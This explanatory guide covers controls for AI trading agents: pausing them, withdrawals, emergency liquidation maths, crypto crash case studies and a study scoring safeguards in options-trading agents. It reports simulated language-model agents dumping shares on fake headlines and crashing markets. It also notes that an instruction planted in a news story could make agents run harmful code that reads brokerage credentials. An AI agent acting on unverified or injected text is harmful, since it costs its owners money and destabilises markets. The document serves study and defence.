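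Robinhood makes similar deductions and also excludes deposits that have not cleared. Customers with margin investing turned on must keep at least $2,000 in the account or turn the feature off. The same exclusions apply to transfers between a customer's own Robinhood accounts, such as from the agent's account to the main one.

Withdrawable cash may still take time to reach the bank. Standard transfers at Robinhood are free, while instant ones can cost 1.75%, up to $150. Both have daily limits, which the owner should look up before an emergency.

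An agent with no withdrawal rights can still reduce the cash available to the owner by buying shares or leaving orders open. If it can use lending vaults, it can also deposit the owner's cash in a vault that later cannot repay it. The owner should therefore restrict vault deposits in the same way as transfers to outside addresses.

### The order of steps

1. **Pause the agent**, so that it cannot spend the cash the owner is trying to withdraw.
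2. **Cancel open orders**, except protective ones, and wait for the venue to confirm. In Robinhood's employee test, disabling the agent did not cancel orders that Robinhood had already received, according to the test agreement from Robinhood.
3. **Reconcile** the agent's records with the broker's, since late fills may have used some of the cash.
4. **Withdraw the free cash** to a destination fixed in advance, but leave enough to support any leveraged positions.
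5. **Decide about the positions**, which the owner can keep, reduce or close.

Withdrawing cash before closing positions can cause a forced sale. Suppose $18,000 of margin supports futures contracts worth $180,000, and the broker closes them if the account's equity falls below $9,000. With $50,000 in the account, the contracts would have to lose about 23% of their value for that to happen.

If the owner withdraws $22,000 before pausing the agent, equity drops to $28,000, and a 10.6% fall in prices is enough for the broker to close the positions. If the waiting orders also fill, they use the reserved $4,000 as margin for another $40,000 of futures. The equity level at which the broker closes the positions then rises in proportion to their size, to $11,000, and a 7.7% fall in prices would reach it.

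Pausing and cancelling first prevents the extra purchases, but the withdrawal still leaves less money to absorb losses. To withstand a 20% fall in the original $180,000 position, the account needs $36,000 to cover the loss plus the $9,000 minimum. An owner who wants that protection can withdraw only $5,000 unless they reduce the position, even though the formula gives a much higher limit. Withdrawing free cash from an account without leverage does not put the positions at risk.

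If a thief has copied the private key of an ordinary crypto wallet, the owner should change the order and move the funds first.

### Should withdrawals have a delay?

A time lock makes a transfer wait for a set period, such as 48 hours. If a thief requests the transfer, the owner has two days to notice and cancel it. But the owner also has to wait, even if they need the money that day to meet a margin call elsewhere.

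The usual compromise is to let transfers to a pre-set address go at once and delay all others. The owner can then send $22,000 to their own wallet today, while a thief with the same key has to wait 48 hours to send it anywhere else. For this to work:

- The delay also has to apply to changes in the rules, or a thief could add an address or shorten the delay and withdraw at once.
- The owner needs an alert on a separate device and a way to cancel the request. A key that can only cancel transfers is safer to keep close at hand than one that can send them.
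- The owner must control the pre-set address and check occasionally that it still works.

The compromise fails if the destination is unavailable, for example because a bank has closed the account or a crypto exchange has stopped accepting deposits. Two pre-set destinations at different companies reduce this risk. A delay on transfers does not stop a thief who takes the money out through trades, as thieves tried to do at Binance in 2018.

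### When a platform stops withdrawals

The owner's controls cannot release money that the platform refuses to pay out. In February 2026, BlockFills, a Chicago crypto lender and trading firm, halted client withdrawals after a fall in crypto prices. Clients could still open and close positions, according to CNA's *Crypto lender BlockFills suspends withdrawals amid faltering bitcoin price*. An agent in such an account could keep losing money that its owner could not withdraw. The owner should pause the agent as soon as withdrawals stop, even if it is working normally.

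A theft can also stop an owner from withdrawing capital. Binance halted transactions on 30 October 2026 after hackers attacked the exchange, and planned to resume withdrawals in phases from 1 November, according to The Business Times' *Binance to resume customer withdrawals in phases from Nov 1 after hack*. Khaleej Times' *Binance sees outflows stabilising as exchange returns online after $6.3 billion heist* (2026) reported that the first phase covered 15 tokens, including bitcoin and ether. Customers holding other tokens had to wait. Binance pledged to cover the losses, but a smaller exchange might not have been able to. An owner can limit this risk only beforehand, by keeping less money on any one platform.

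### Pooled vaults

In a pooled vault, many depositors each own a fraction of one set of assets. An agent may manage the vault or deposit its owner's money there. No depositor can pause trading for their share alone, and each withdrawal affects what remains for the others.

Suppose ten people each deposit $100,000 in a vault. The vault then loses $200,000, leaving $400,000 in cash and $400,000 in assets that nobody can sell quickly. If it still pays withdrawals at the old value, the first four people to leave take $100,000 each and use up the cash. The other six are left with the $400,000 of assets, or about $66,700 each, instead of a fair share of $80,000.

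Using the correct value corrects the amount each person is owed, but the first five people to withdraw could still take $80,000 each in cash, and the other five would have to wait. A fairer method pays each person $40,000 in cash and leaves them with a $40,000 claim on the other assets.

The main argument for freezing withdrawals as well as trading after a large loss is that it can stop people who leave early from taking the remaining assets. Stream Finance, a crypto investment platform, suspended deposits and withdrawals in November 2025 after an outside fund manager disclosed a loss of about $93 million (The Block, *Stream Finance halts withdrawals and deposits after $93 million loss disclosed*, 2025). Stream's token, designed to be worth a dollar, fell as low as $0.29 (Roy, *Stream Finance halts withdrawals after $93M loss and xUSD depeg*, 2025). The freeze could protect the remaining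 assets, but it did not protect anyone who had to sell the token that day.

Withdrawals can also stop without a freeze. *Sky founder's debt leaves $160M stUSDS deposits trapped* (Harrison, 2026) describes a lending market run by the crypto project Sky. By 19 November 2026, borrowers had been using all the available money for several days, so depositors could not withdraw about $160 million. Borrowers' interest rate had risen from 5% a month earlier to 25%, which should have encouraged them to repay. But Sky's founder reportedly accounted for about half of the borrowing, and liquidations were paused, so the market was not selling borrowers' collateral to recover the money.

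An operator could use a freeze to hide a loss or keep collecting fees, and a thief with the pause key could trap everyone's money. A sensible default is to stop the agent and new deposits but keep withdrawals open as long as the vault can value its assets correctly and pay everyone fairly. If it cannot, the contract should freeze withdrawals only for a fixed period, such as seven days, and then pay out the available cash in proportion to each person's share.

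### If the operator disappears

If the company that runs an agent closes, an owner with a separate brokerage account can still log in and withdraw money. If a US broker fails, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation can replace up to $500,000 in missing securities and cash, of which at most $250,000 can be for cash. It does not cover trading losses or, according to Robinhood, crypto held by Robinhood customers.

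In a pooled vault, depositors may be unable to withdraw their money if the operator must approve each withdrawal. If depositors can call the withdrawal function themselves, they can take out the available cash without the operator, but someone still has to close the open positions to free the rest. The contract can give a backup key the right to do this once the operator has been inactive for, say, 30 days. That key should be able to close positions and return the proceeds to the vault, but not open new positions or choose where the money goes.

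## When should an agent's positions be sold in an emergency, and how?

Emergency liquidation means closing an agent's positions quickly, by a procedure set in advance. It makes sense if the positions could lose more than the owner can afford, or if a broker or exchange is about to sell them anyway. A fault that justifies pausing the agent does not by itself justify selling, because it does not lower the value of the shares the agent holds.

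### Hold, hedge, reduce or sell

| Response | When it is safer | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The owner can bear the maximum loss, and the alarm may be false or buyers are scarce | The price keeps falling |
| Hedge | Buyers are scarce, but a related option or future trades freely | The hedge costs money and can fail in a crash |
| Reduce gradually | The position is large for its market, and no forced sale is near | The price falls during the sale |
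| Sell at once | The loss has no limit, or a margin call is close | A poor price, and no way to undo a false alarm |

Holding makes sense for the earlier $50,000 account, which has $40,000 of shares bought with cash. The owner can lose at most $40,000 on the shares, and nobody can force a sale. Selling at every alarm would also be expensive. In the earlier example of a broker with 10,000 agents, 27 of 29 daily stops were false alarms. If the $40,000 were in a thinly traded token that cost 1% to sell and 1% to buy back, each false alarm would cost the owner about $800.

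An uncovered call that the agent has sold should instead be bought back without waiting. If the alarm is false, the owner loses only the price of buying it back, whereas the possible loss from waiting has no limit. An approaching margin call is also a reason to close positions, because in a forced sale the broker chooses the time and the owner has no say over the price.

Some positions result from the fault, like the $6.65 billion of shares that Knight's router bought and sold short in 2012. Nobody at Knight had chosen those positions, so the only reason to keep any of them for a while was the cost of closing them quickly.

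A hedge gives the owner time to find out what went wrong. Say an account holds 300 shares at $50, and put options that give the right to sell at $48 cost $1 per share. Three contracts cost $300. Until they expire, the account can lose at most another $900, made up of $600 on the shares and $300 on the options. But options usually become more expensive after a sharp fall, and a hedge with futures needs its own margin.

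### The cost of selling quickly

A fast sale pushes the price down, and a slow one leaves the seller exposed while the price moves for other reasons. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, put both effects into one model. For an owner who sells at an even pace, it gives approximately:

**Expected cost of price impact = ηX²/T**

**Variance of the cost = σ²X²T/3**

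- **X** is the number of shares to sell.
- **T** is the length of the sale, here in trading days.
- **η** (eta) measures how far the selling price drops, in dollars per share, for each extra share sold per day.
- **σ** (sigma) is the volatility, here the standard deviation of the daily price change in dollars per share.

The first formula follows from the selling speed, X/T, which lowers the selling price by ηX/T, a loss the owner takes on each of X shares. The second uses the average square of the holding, which is X²/3 because the holding shrinks steadily from X to zero. The full cost also includes fees, half the gap between the buying and selling prices, and a lasting fall in the price that is the same at any selling speed.

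Suppose a fund's agent holds 100,000 shares at $50. Volatility is $1 a day, or 2%, and η is one millionth of a dollar, so selling the whole position over a day lowers the selling price by 10 cents.

| Length of the sale | Expected impact cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One trading day | $10,000 | $57,700 |
| A quarter of a day | $40,000 | $28,900 |
| A sixteenth of a day, about 24 minutes | $160,000 | $14,400 |

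Selling four times as fast quadruples the cost and halves the standard deviation. The choice between the rows depends on the owner's risk aversion, λ (lambda), which is the number of dollars of expected cost the owner would accept to lower the variance by one squared dollar. The best even pace minimises ηX²/T + λσ²X²T/3. The first term falls as T grows and the second rises, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

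**T = √(3η / (λσ²))**

If the owner's risk aversion, λ, is three millionths, the fund should sell over one day. If λ is 16 times higher, it should sell over a quarter of a day. Almgren and Chriss also derive the best uneven schedule, which sells fastest at the start. With no outside deadline, the holding shrinks to about 37% of its size every √(η/(λσ²)) days, a period they call the trade's "half-life".

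The formula for T does not include the number of shares, so the recommended selling time is the same for 1,000 shares as for a million. This follows from the assumption that impact grows in proportion to speed. Almgren and Chriss suggest using a higher η for very large positions.

The model also assumes stable conditions, which are rare in an emergency. In a crash, volatility rises, which favours a faster sale, but buyers also withdraw, which raises η and favours a slower one. A program that relies on last week's values could therefore sell too fast or too slowly. A margin deadline overrides the formula, because a sale planned for a full day is useless if the broker will close the position in an hour.

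### How order size affects the price

Measured price impact grows more slowly with size than a straight line. Researchers describe it with the square-root rule:

**Price impact ≈ Y × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)**

Y is a constant of roughly one. If Y is one and daily volatility is 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.2%, and an order for 25% moves it by about 1%. The larger order is 25 times the size but has only five times the impact per share.

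*The "double" square-root law* (2025) calls the rule one of the most robust empirical regularities of the past 30 years. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks*, support it with a complete survey of the Tokyo exchange. For Apple shares, *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) finds the same square-root relationship, but with a Y of about 0.7, or 0.34 after correcting for errors in reconstructing the orders. With a Y of 0.34, the two impacts above would be only 0.07% and 0.34%.

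Price impact matters little to a retail owner selling a heavily traded stock. Selling $40,000 of a stock that trades $1 billion a day would move the price by about 0.013%, or $5 on the whole position. Selling $40,000 of a token with the same volatility that trades only $160,000 a day would move the price by 1%, or $400. Both figures assume an ordinary day. Selling during a crash can cost far more because few buyers remain.

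### The price that triggers a forced sale

When a leveraged position is losing money, the owner has limited time to close it. Exchanges for perpetual futures close such positions themselves before the losses exceed the trader's collateral. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that they do this to keep their assets above what they owe to traders.

The purchase price P0, the leverage L, and the maintenance margin m determine the price that triggers the forced sale of a long position. The maintenance margin is the smallest equity the exchange accepts, as a fraction of the position's current value.

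1. The owner's money covers 1/L of the purchase price, and the other P0(1 − 1/L) is in effect a loan.
2. At a new price P, the owner's equity is P − P0(1 − 1/L).
3. The exchange sells when that equity falls to mP.
4. Solving for the price gives **P = P0(1 − 1/L) / (1 − m)**.

With a maintenance margin of 0.5%, and leaving fees aside, the formula gives these results:

| Leverage | Fall that triggers a forced sale |
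|---|---|
| 2 times | 49.7% |
| 5 times | 19.6% |
| 10 times | 9.5% |
| 20 times | 4.5% |
| 50 times | 1.5% |

At ten times leverage, an owner with $1,000 of margin holds a $10,000 position. A price fall of about 9.5% leaves only $45 of the margin, and a 10% fall leaves nothing. If the token's daily volatility is 5% and its returns are normally distributed, the price has about a one in 18 chance of falling to the forced-sale level, about 9.5% down, within a day.

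The owner's procedure has to take effect before the forced sale. Selling half the position after a 5% fall lowers the forced-sale level from 9.5% to 14.6% below the purchase price. Adding $500 of collateral instead lowers it by the same amount but puts another $500 at risk. The agent should not be able to add collateral on its own, because a faulty agent could use up the owner's savings keeping one bad trade open.

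The formula assumes that the collateral keeps its value. If the margin is in a token that also falls, the exchange will sell sooner.

### A procedure run by fixed code

A model that has just failed should not decide what to sell, so ordinary code has to do it. The monitoring software that pauses the agent should not be able to sell. A separate program can run the sale, using its own credentials that allow it only to reduce positions. It starts when the owner asks, or when the broker's figures show an unbounded risk or an approaching forced sale. The numbers below are examples.

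1. **Cancel orders.** The program blocks the agent and cancels its open orders, except the protective ones.
2. **Reconcile.** It reads the positions from the broker's records. If it cannot confirm how many shares the account holds, it alerts the owner and sells none of them.
3. **Close unbounded risks.** It buys back short shares and uncovered calls before it sells anything else.
4. **Reduce leverage.** It shrinks any leveraged position until a forced sale is at least 20% away.
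5. **Keep hedges whole.** It closes both parts of a hedged position in one combined order, or keeps both. If the broker does not accept combined orders, the program buys back the sold option first and then sells the protective one.
6. **Sell the rest in slices, if the owner's rules require it.** Each slice is at most 5% of recent trading volume, with a price limit 0.5% below the best current offer to buy. After every fill, the program shrinks any protective order by the same amount, so that two orders never sell the same shares.
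7. **Retry or escalate.** If a slice does not fill within 30 seconds, the program cancels the remainder, waits for confirmation and sets a new limit from the current price. If the price falls 3% below its level at the start, the program calls the owner.
8. **Reconcile again.** It reports what it sold, at what prices, and what is left.

If the market trades 1,000 shares a minute and the program sells 5% of that volume, that is 50 shares a minute, so selling 600 shares takes 12 minutes. The order in which the program closes positions matters more than the speed. Suppose the account holds those 600 shares, a put spread and 100 shares sold short. If the program sold the 600 shares first, the short position would stay open for those 12 minutes, although it is the only one of the three whose loss has no limit.

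### A price limit or a certain exit

No order type guarantees both a minimum price and a sale. A limit order may never fill, and a market order may fill at a very low price.

Suppose a share closes at $50, and the program leaves an order to sell with a limit of $49.50. The next morning the share opens at $45 and falls to $40, so the order stays unfilled. A market order would have sold near $45. If the share had instead recovered to $50 by noon, the limit order would have sold at about $49.50, roughly 10% more than the market order.

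The owner should decide beforehand what the program does if an order doesn't fill at its limit price and nobody answers the call in step 7. For shares bought with cash, the program can stop selling and hold the rest, because the worst loss is known. For a leveraged position, it should keep lowering the limit in small steps, because the exchange will soon sell the position at any available price. For a short position, it has to keep raising the limit on its buy order until the order fills, because any fixed limit could leave the account with an unbounded loss.

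### MakerDAO's auctions of March 2020

A forced sale without a minimum price can go very wrong. MakerDAO, the crypto project now called Sky, lent customers Dai, a token intended to be worth one dollar. In March 2020, a borrower had to lock ether in a contract called a vault, and the ether had to be worth at least 150% of the debt. If its value fell below that level, the contract auctioned it in lots of 50 ether to bidders called keepers, who paid in Dai. The proceeds covered the debt and a 13% penalty, and the borrower received the rest. A borrower with $15,000 of ether and a debt of 10,000 Dai could expect up to $3,700 back.

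On 12 March, ether fell 43%, from $194 to $111. *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*, by the blockchain data company Glassnode, describes how traders rushing to react overloaded the Ethereum network. Network fees rose more than sixfold, and updates to MakerDAO's price feed got stuck in the queue. The feed still gave $166 when the real price was about $130.

The delay gave some borrowers extra time to repay. But when the update arrived, the recorded price dropped by more than 20% in a single step. Some borrowers used software that would rescue their vaults if they fell to a set level. The drop took these vaults below both that level and the 150% minimum at once, so the software could not act in time.

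The fall set off 4,447 auctions, according to MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020). Only about four keepers were active. One, run by the project's own foundation, had technical problems for hours, and another ran out of Dai. The other two bid almost nothing and often won. Glassnode estimates that keepers obtained over $8 million of ether this way. Borrowers whose ether sold for nothing lost the surplus they should have received.

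The auctions also left MakerDAO about 5.4 million Dai short, and it sold newly created tokens to cover the gap. Keepers' monthly profit from MakerDAO's auctions reached $13.13 million, according to *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021). MakerDAO found too little evidence to determine whether the near-zero bids were an attack.

MakerDAO soon lengthened the auctions and raised the maximum lot from 50 to 500 ether. A later redesign, described in *StableSims* (2022), took the starting price from the price feed and required the auction to be restarted before the price could drop too far. It also let keepers borrow the money for a bid within the same transaction, so they no longer needed a stock of Dai.

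A borrower's own procedure could have helped only by repaying part of the debt early, while the collateral was still well above the 150% level. It would also have needed a price from outside the congested network and a fee high enough to get its transaction processed.

### The liquidations of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, the US government announced large tariffs on Chinese imports. Within 24 hours, exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of leveraged crypto positions, a one-day record, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026).

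*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start of the cascade to 20:50 UTC. Prices on Binance hit their low between 21:20 and 21:21, according to Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*. An owner without an automatic procedure had about half an hour to notice, decide and sell before the low.

Forced sales can spread from the most indebted traders to more cautious ones. On the figures above, a 4.5% fall triggers the sale of positions at 20 times leverage. Those sales push the price closer to the 9.5% fall that triggers sales at ten times leverage. Early warnings are unreliable. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* covers seven cascades, and price movements showed a statistical change before five of them, but not before the other two, which include October 2025.

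An exchange can also close traders' winning positions if traders on the other side run out of collateral and nobody will take over the losing positions. This is called auto-deleveraging. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way that day, and describes a burst of closures between 21:16 and 21:21. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) cites reports that Binance and other major exchanges did the same.

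Auto-deleveraging can remove a hedge when the owner needs it most. If an agent holds a token and has sold a future against it, the short position gains value in a crash. The exchange may close that position at a profit and leave the account with an unhedged token whose price is still falling. The liquidation program therefore has to check its hedges against the exchange's records throughout the sale.

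Some Binance customers also had collateral that lost value. USDe, a token meant to track the dollar, fell to $0.65 on Binance but barely moved on other platforms, according to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*. Binance valued the collateral at its own prices, so an owner with 1,000 USDe behind a $10,000 position would have faced a forced sale after the position fell 6%, instead of 9.5%.

Binance denies that USDe and two similar tokens caused the crash, on the grounds that they lost their pegs severely only after 21:36, about 15 minutes after the market's low. The timing supports Binance on the cause of the wider crash, but it does not justify valuing collateral at a price found on one exchange. Binance paid customers about $283 million for losses caused by the three tokens. Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) reports that the company acknowledged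 "technical issues" and promised another $300 million to customers whose positions had been forcibly liquidated. Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) reports that Changpeng Zhao, the company's former chief executive, later called accusations that Binance was responsible for the crash "far-fetched".

Binance also said that years-old limit orders had added to the steep falls of some smaller tokens, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). Once newer buyers have withdrawn, a market sell order can trade with a buy order placed long ago at a tiny fraction of the current price. A price limit on each slice of a voluntary sale protects against this.

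### What happens when many agents sell

Agents can start a similar spiral without leverage. Wang and Saxena tested this in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, using their FARSIGHT framework. They measured how three language models trade, then put hundreds of agents that behaved the same way into a simulated market.

Each model held 300 shares and received 108 market situations, three times each. Half the situations included an unsourced headline saying that US regulators were investigating the company. DeepSeek's and Gemini's models sold every time they saw the headline, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. Nearly every sale covered the whole position. Without the headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek usually sold after a 6% fall if its position was already losing money, and Gemini often bought after a fall.

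In replays of real hoaxes, all three models sold everything on a fake press release from 2000 about the company Emulex. On a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013, DeepSeek and Gemini almost always sold, while Luna nearly always held and usually asked for confirmation. However, Gemini sold in 96% of cases when the tweet mentioned "the President", but in only 28% when it contained Barack Obama's name, as the original did. Gemini probably recognised the famous hoax, and that would not help it with a new one.

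The simulated market had one stock worth $100. Ordinary traders bought below that price and sold above it, and each agent made a decision every four minutes. Without agents, the fake headline lowered the price by 0.1%. Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as a crash. The market crashed in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% with 200. With 400 agents, it crashed in every run, whichever model the agents used, and the owners lost 5.2% of their holdings on average.

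The speed of the sales mattered more than their size. The market fell only 2.6% when 120,000 shares were sold over ten minutes. Two hundred agents held just 60,000 shares between them, but they sold within four minutes. When each of the 200 agents split its sale into four orders, no run crashed, but splitting the sales did not help with 400 agents.

The US exchange pause described earlier, Limit Up-Limit Down, never started in the 300 runs with the fake headline. The simulated version stopped trading for five minutes if the price stayed for 15 seconds at the edge of a 5% band around its five-minute average. The pause helped in a larger crash that began with another seller, where it stopped trading twice per run. With the pause, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%. The fall reached 17.3% without it. The market-wide stops that the Bank of England is studying would be a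 further safeguard.

Controls outside the model worked better. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Larger crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents present | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Position cap and 3% loss limit that halts the agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
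| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze, position cap and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

With only the cap and loss limit, 6% of the headline runs still crashed, because the agents sold before any of them had lost 3%. With the freeze added, no run crashed. Requiring a second source stopped the fake headline but did not stop agents that reacted to falling prices. In practice, it could also let through a false story that a second outlet had copied from the first.

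### Should a breached limit halt the agent or sell?

Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss, which sold each agent's position once it had lost 3%. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past their own 3% limits, and those agents' sales pushed more agents past theirs. The automatic freeze did not prevent this in the larger crash, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. The researchers conclude that when many agents trade the same stock, a breached limit should halt the agent without selling its position.

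Holding is a sound default for shares bought with cash, but the simulation's conditions favoured it. The ordinary traders in the simulation knew that the stock was worth $100 and kept buying until the price recovered. A real company can lose most of its value and never regain it. Holding also did better in the earlier test with true bad news, but that result depended on the agents all selling together.

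The number of agents needed for a crash is also uncertain. When each agent ran on its own schedule of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of the headline runs and 600 crashed it in 97%. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to crash the market in every run. Those 1,500 are about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood had reported by September, but they would all have to hold the same stock and react alike.

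None of the simulated agents had borrowed money. If an agent trading at ten times leverage is halted after a 3% loss, its position stays open, and the exchange will sell it, along with many others, if the price falls another 7%. The owner of such a position should sell part of it early, in several smaller orders, or better, keep the leverage low enough that an ordinary crash cannot force a sale. A broker that offers automatic selling should not give every customer the same default trigger, because thousands of accounts could then sell at the same price.

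## Which of these controls do today's trading agents have?

Most options-trading agents available today have no enforced limit on maximum loss and no enforced kill switch. The evidence comes mainly from *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, an October 2026 study in which Wang and Saxena scored 26 options systems.

### How the study chose and scored systems

Wang and Saxena ran six searches on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 765 different projects. A keyword filter reduced these to 468, which they read. They kept a project if a language model proposed, made or vetoed options decisions, or if the project gave such a model the tools to do so. The project also had to read options data and have enough public documentation to score. This left 215 projects. Most of the projects they rejected at this stage were not trading systems, had no language model in the decision, or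 copied another project.

Developers created 198 of the 215 projects in 2026, including 129 within two weeks of a programming contest that required entrants to trade options through the broker Alpaca. On GitHub, 161 of the 215 have no stars, which users give to projects to bookmark them.

The 26 scored systems include all that the researchers found in three groups: eight interfaces that brokers and exchanges offer to agents, two academic systems, and seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars. The researchers picked the other nine from less popular projects to cover unusual designs, such as agents that can only veto trades. These nine show what developers can build, but not what is common.

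Each system received a score on 18 safeguards. Seven concern market stress and honest mistakes, such as calculating the maximum loss before a trade. Eleven concern attacks, such as checking where a news story came from. There are three possible scores:

- **Full:** code, configuration or platform policy enforces the safeguard outside the model.
- **Partial:** the safeguard exists, but it relies on the model following an instruction, is optional, or is one the agent can clear itself.
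- **None:** the public documents describe no such safeguard.

schwab-mcp, an unofficial connector to the broker Charles Schwab, asks a person to approve each order through the chat service Discord. It gets only partial credit for a pre-trade limit because users can turn the approvals off with a documented setting named "jesus-take-the-wheel".

### The main results

The last column leaves out the nine hand-picked systems. Rows with smaller totals also leave out systems that can't place orders.

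| Finding | All systems | Without the hand-picked nine |
|---|---|---|
| Can trade with no mandatory human step | 17 of 26 | 13 of 17 |
| Can reach an unbounded loss | 13 of 26 | 11 of 17 |
| Pre-trade limit outside the model | 10 of 22 | 4 of 15 |
| Maximum loss calculated and enforced | 4 of 22 | 2 of 15 |
| Monitoring with a kill switch | 5 of 22 | 2 of 15 |
| Least privilege | 3 of 26 | 1 of 17 |
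| Authentication of text sources | 0 of 26 | 0 of 17 |

The hand-picked systems make the overall results look better. Without them, the share with a pre-trade limit falls from 45% to 27%.

Six of the eight broker interfaces let an agent place orders with unlimited potential losses. The exceptions are Robinhood and Alpaca, which don't let agents sell uncovered options. The scores assume that the customer has the broker's highest options approval level, so a customer with a lower level may be unable to place these orders.

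Three of the six, from the crypto exchange OKX and the US brokers Public and Webull, also have no approval step and no documented pre-trade limit on options orders. Rule 15c3-5 still applies to US brokers with market access, but it doesn't require them to cap the customer's loss.

The figure of ten systems with a pre-trade limit overstates how common these limits are, because Wang and Saxena also give full credit for mandatory human approval. Their evidence for Interactive Brokers, TradeStation and a small crypto-options program describes approval, not a numerical limit. They also give tastytrade full credit, although they say its only built-in order check is the dry-run code, which the agent can request and use itself. The other six are open-source projects, five of them hand-picked. So none of the eight broker interfaces clearly earned full credit for a numerical limit on every order.

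Five systems have a fully enforced kill switch. Three are in the hand-picked group, and the other two are Robinhood's and openalgo, an open-source trading platform. The definition of full credit requires logging, alerts and a kill switch, but doesn't mention cancelling pending orders.

No system authenticates the text it reads or checks market data against an independent source. Eight get partial credit for instructing the model to be careful about sources. The shortage of maximum-loss limits is probably more serious, because such a limit caps the loss from a bad order whether it resulted from a false story, a true but misleading one, or the model's own mistake.

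### Why the best-guarded designs are little used

Two systems, alpaca-options-agent and Agentic-Trader, enforce the most safeguards outside the model, with eight each. The first has no stars and the second has three. No broker interface enforces more than three safeguards. Of the two open-source platforms with the most stars, openalgo enforces two and lumibot enforces none. Wang and Saxena conclude that the most widely adopted designs have the fewest safeguards.

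The comparison doesn't show that unpopular projects are usually safer, because both leading systems come from the hand-picked group. Another 201 eligible projects remain unscored, and many may have no safeguards. Stars are also a rough measure of use. openalgo and lumibot are general trading platforms, so some of their stars probably come from people who have never connected an agent.

The purpose of each system probably explains much of the difference. alpaca-options-agent was a contest entry that trades simulated money. Ordinary code selects each spread and checks the risk, and the language model can only reject the spread. Its developer had one strategy in mind, so he or she could forbid everything else. A broker or general platform has customers with many strategies, so each restriction removes something a customer may want.

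Counting safeguards is also a poor way to rank these products. Some of the 18, such as checking an agent's stored memories, concern software that the customer runs, so a broker's interface is unlikely to get credit for them. Robinhood has only three: maximum-loss enforcement, least privilege, and monitoring with a kill switch. But those three matter more than several data-quality checks to an owner worried about losing more than the deposit.

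### How reliable the scores are

Wang and Saxena scored the systems from public documents and did not test them by sending orders. The scores therefore leave out safeguards that a broker uses but doesn't document, and they count documented safeguards even if a customer has switched them off. Private trading firms are not included because their systems are not public.

The scores also describe a single date, and products have changed since. The study scores each system in its most permissive setting, so Interactive Brokers' newer Autonomous Trading option would raise the number of systems with no mandatory human step from 17 to 18. Robinhood may have become more restrictive, since Finder's account of its newer documentation mentions only long options orders.

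One person scored the first 13 systems. A language model helped score the other 13 and helped recheck their most important scores in a second pass. No second person independently scored the full set. In the researchers' earlier study of academic designs, a language model's ratings differed from those of human experts on 53% of judgments. The tasks were not identical, but this disagreement is a reason to distrust close calls between full and partial credit. Other findings, such as whether an order function has a confirmation step, are easier to verify.

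The results don't apply to agents that can only buy shares with deposited cash, because they can't lose more than that cash even if they have none of the 18 safeguards. The study examines what could go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does. Wang and Saxena found no public report of a loss from an autonomous options agent.

### Academic designs and their code

Published research designs did no better. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena used their FARSIGHT framework to rate 15 academic trading agents on nine measures. Four of these measure how well an agent handles a market crash: whether it notices the crash early, reacts quickly, contains losses and recovers. On those four, 39 of the 60 ratings were "no credit" and none were "full credit". No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model.

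The other five measures cover security, and only 9 of their 75 ratings were full credit. In all 9 cases, the design lacked the feature that an attacker would use. For example, an agent with no long-term memory gets full credit for resisting memory attacks.

A paper may leave out a control that the software has, so the researchers also examined the code of the seven designs with an official release. They audited each design three times, separately, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and searched the code for commands that place orders. None of the seven enforces a stop-loss, position cap or drawdown limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a number that the model writes in its report. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the code contains neither.

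However, none of the seven can place an order. A program that prints "sell 300 shares" or tests a strategy on old prices has no orders to block and cannot lose anyone's money, so missing limits are a much smaller fault in research code than in a product. They become a problem when somebody connects the program to a brokerage account, because that person has to write every order check from scratch. This could easily happen with TradingAgents, which has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub.

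Some of the faults are dangerous even without a brokerage connection. ContestTrade and FinRobot, two of the seven, run model-written code directly on the user's computer, without a sandbox. An instruction planted in a news story could therefore cause harmful code to run there, and that code might read any brokerage credentials stored on the machine.

### A deployment with enforced limits

Prediction Arena, the trading experiment on Kalshi, had much stricter controls. Zhang and colleagues put their own software between the agents and the exchange. It let the agents use only approved tools for trading, searching the web and keeping notes, and rejected any other request. The agents could not run commands on the computer, open its files or contact the exchange directly.

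The software checked that agents could pay for their trades, capped each market at 15% of the account, and ruled out borrowing and transfers. After each round of trading, every 15 to 45 minutes, it also compared balances, positions and profits with the exchange's records. People also monitored the experiment.

Under the options study's definitions, this setup would probably earn full credit for both pre-trade limits and least privilege. Only two of the 26 options systems have both, and those two trade with simulated money.

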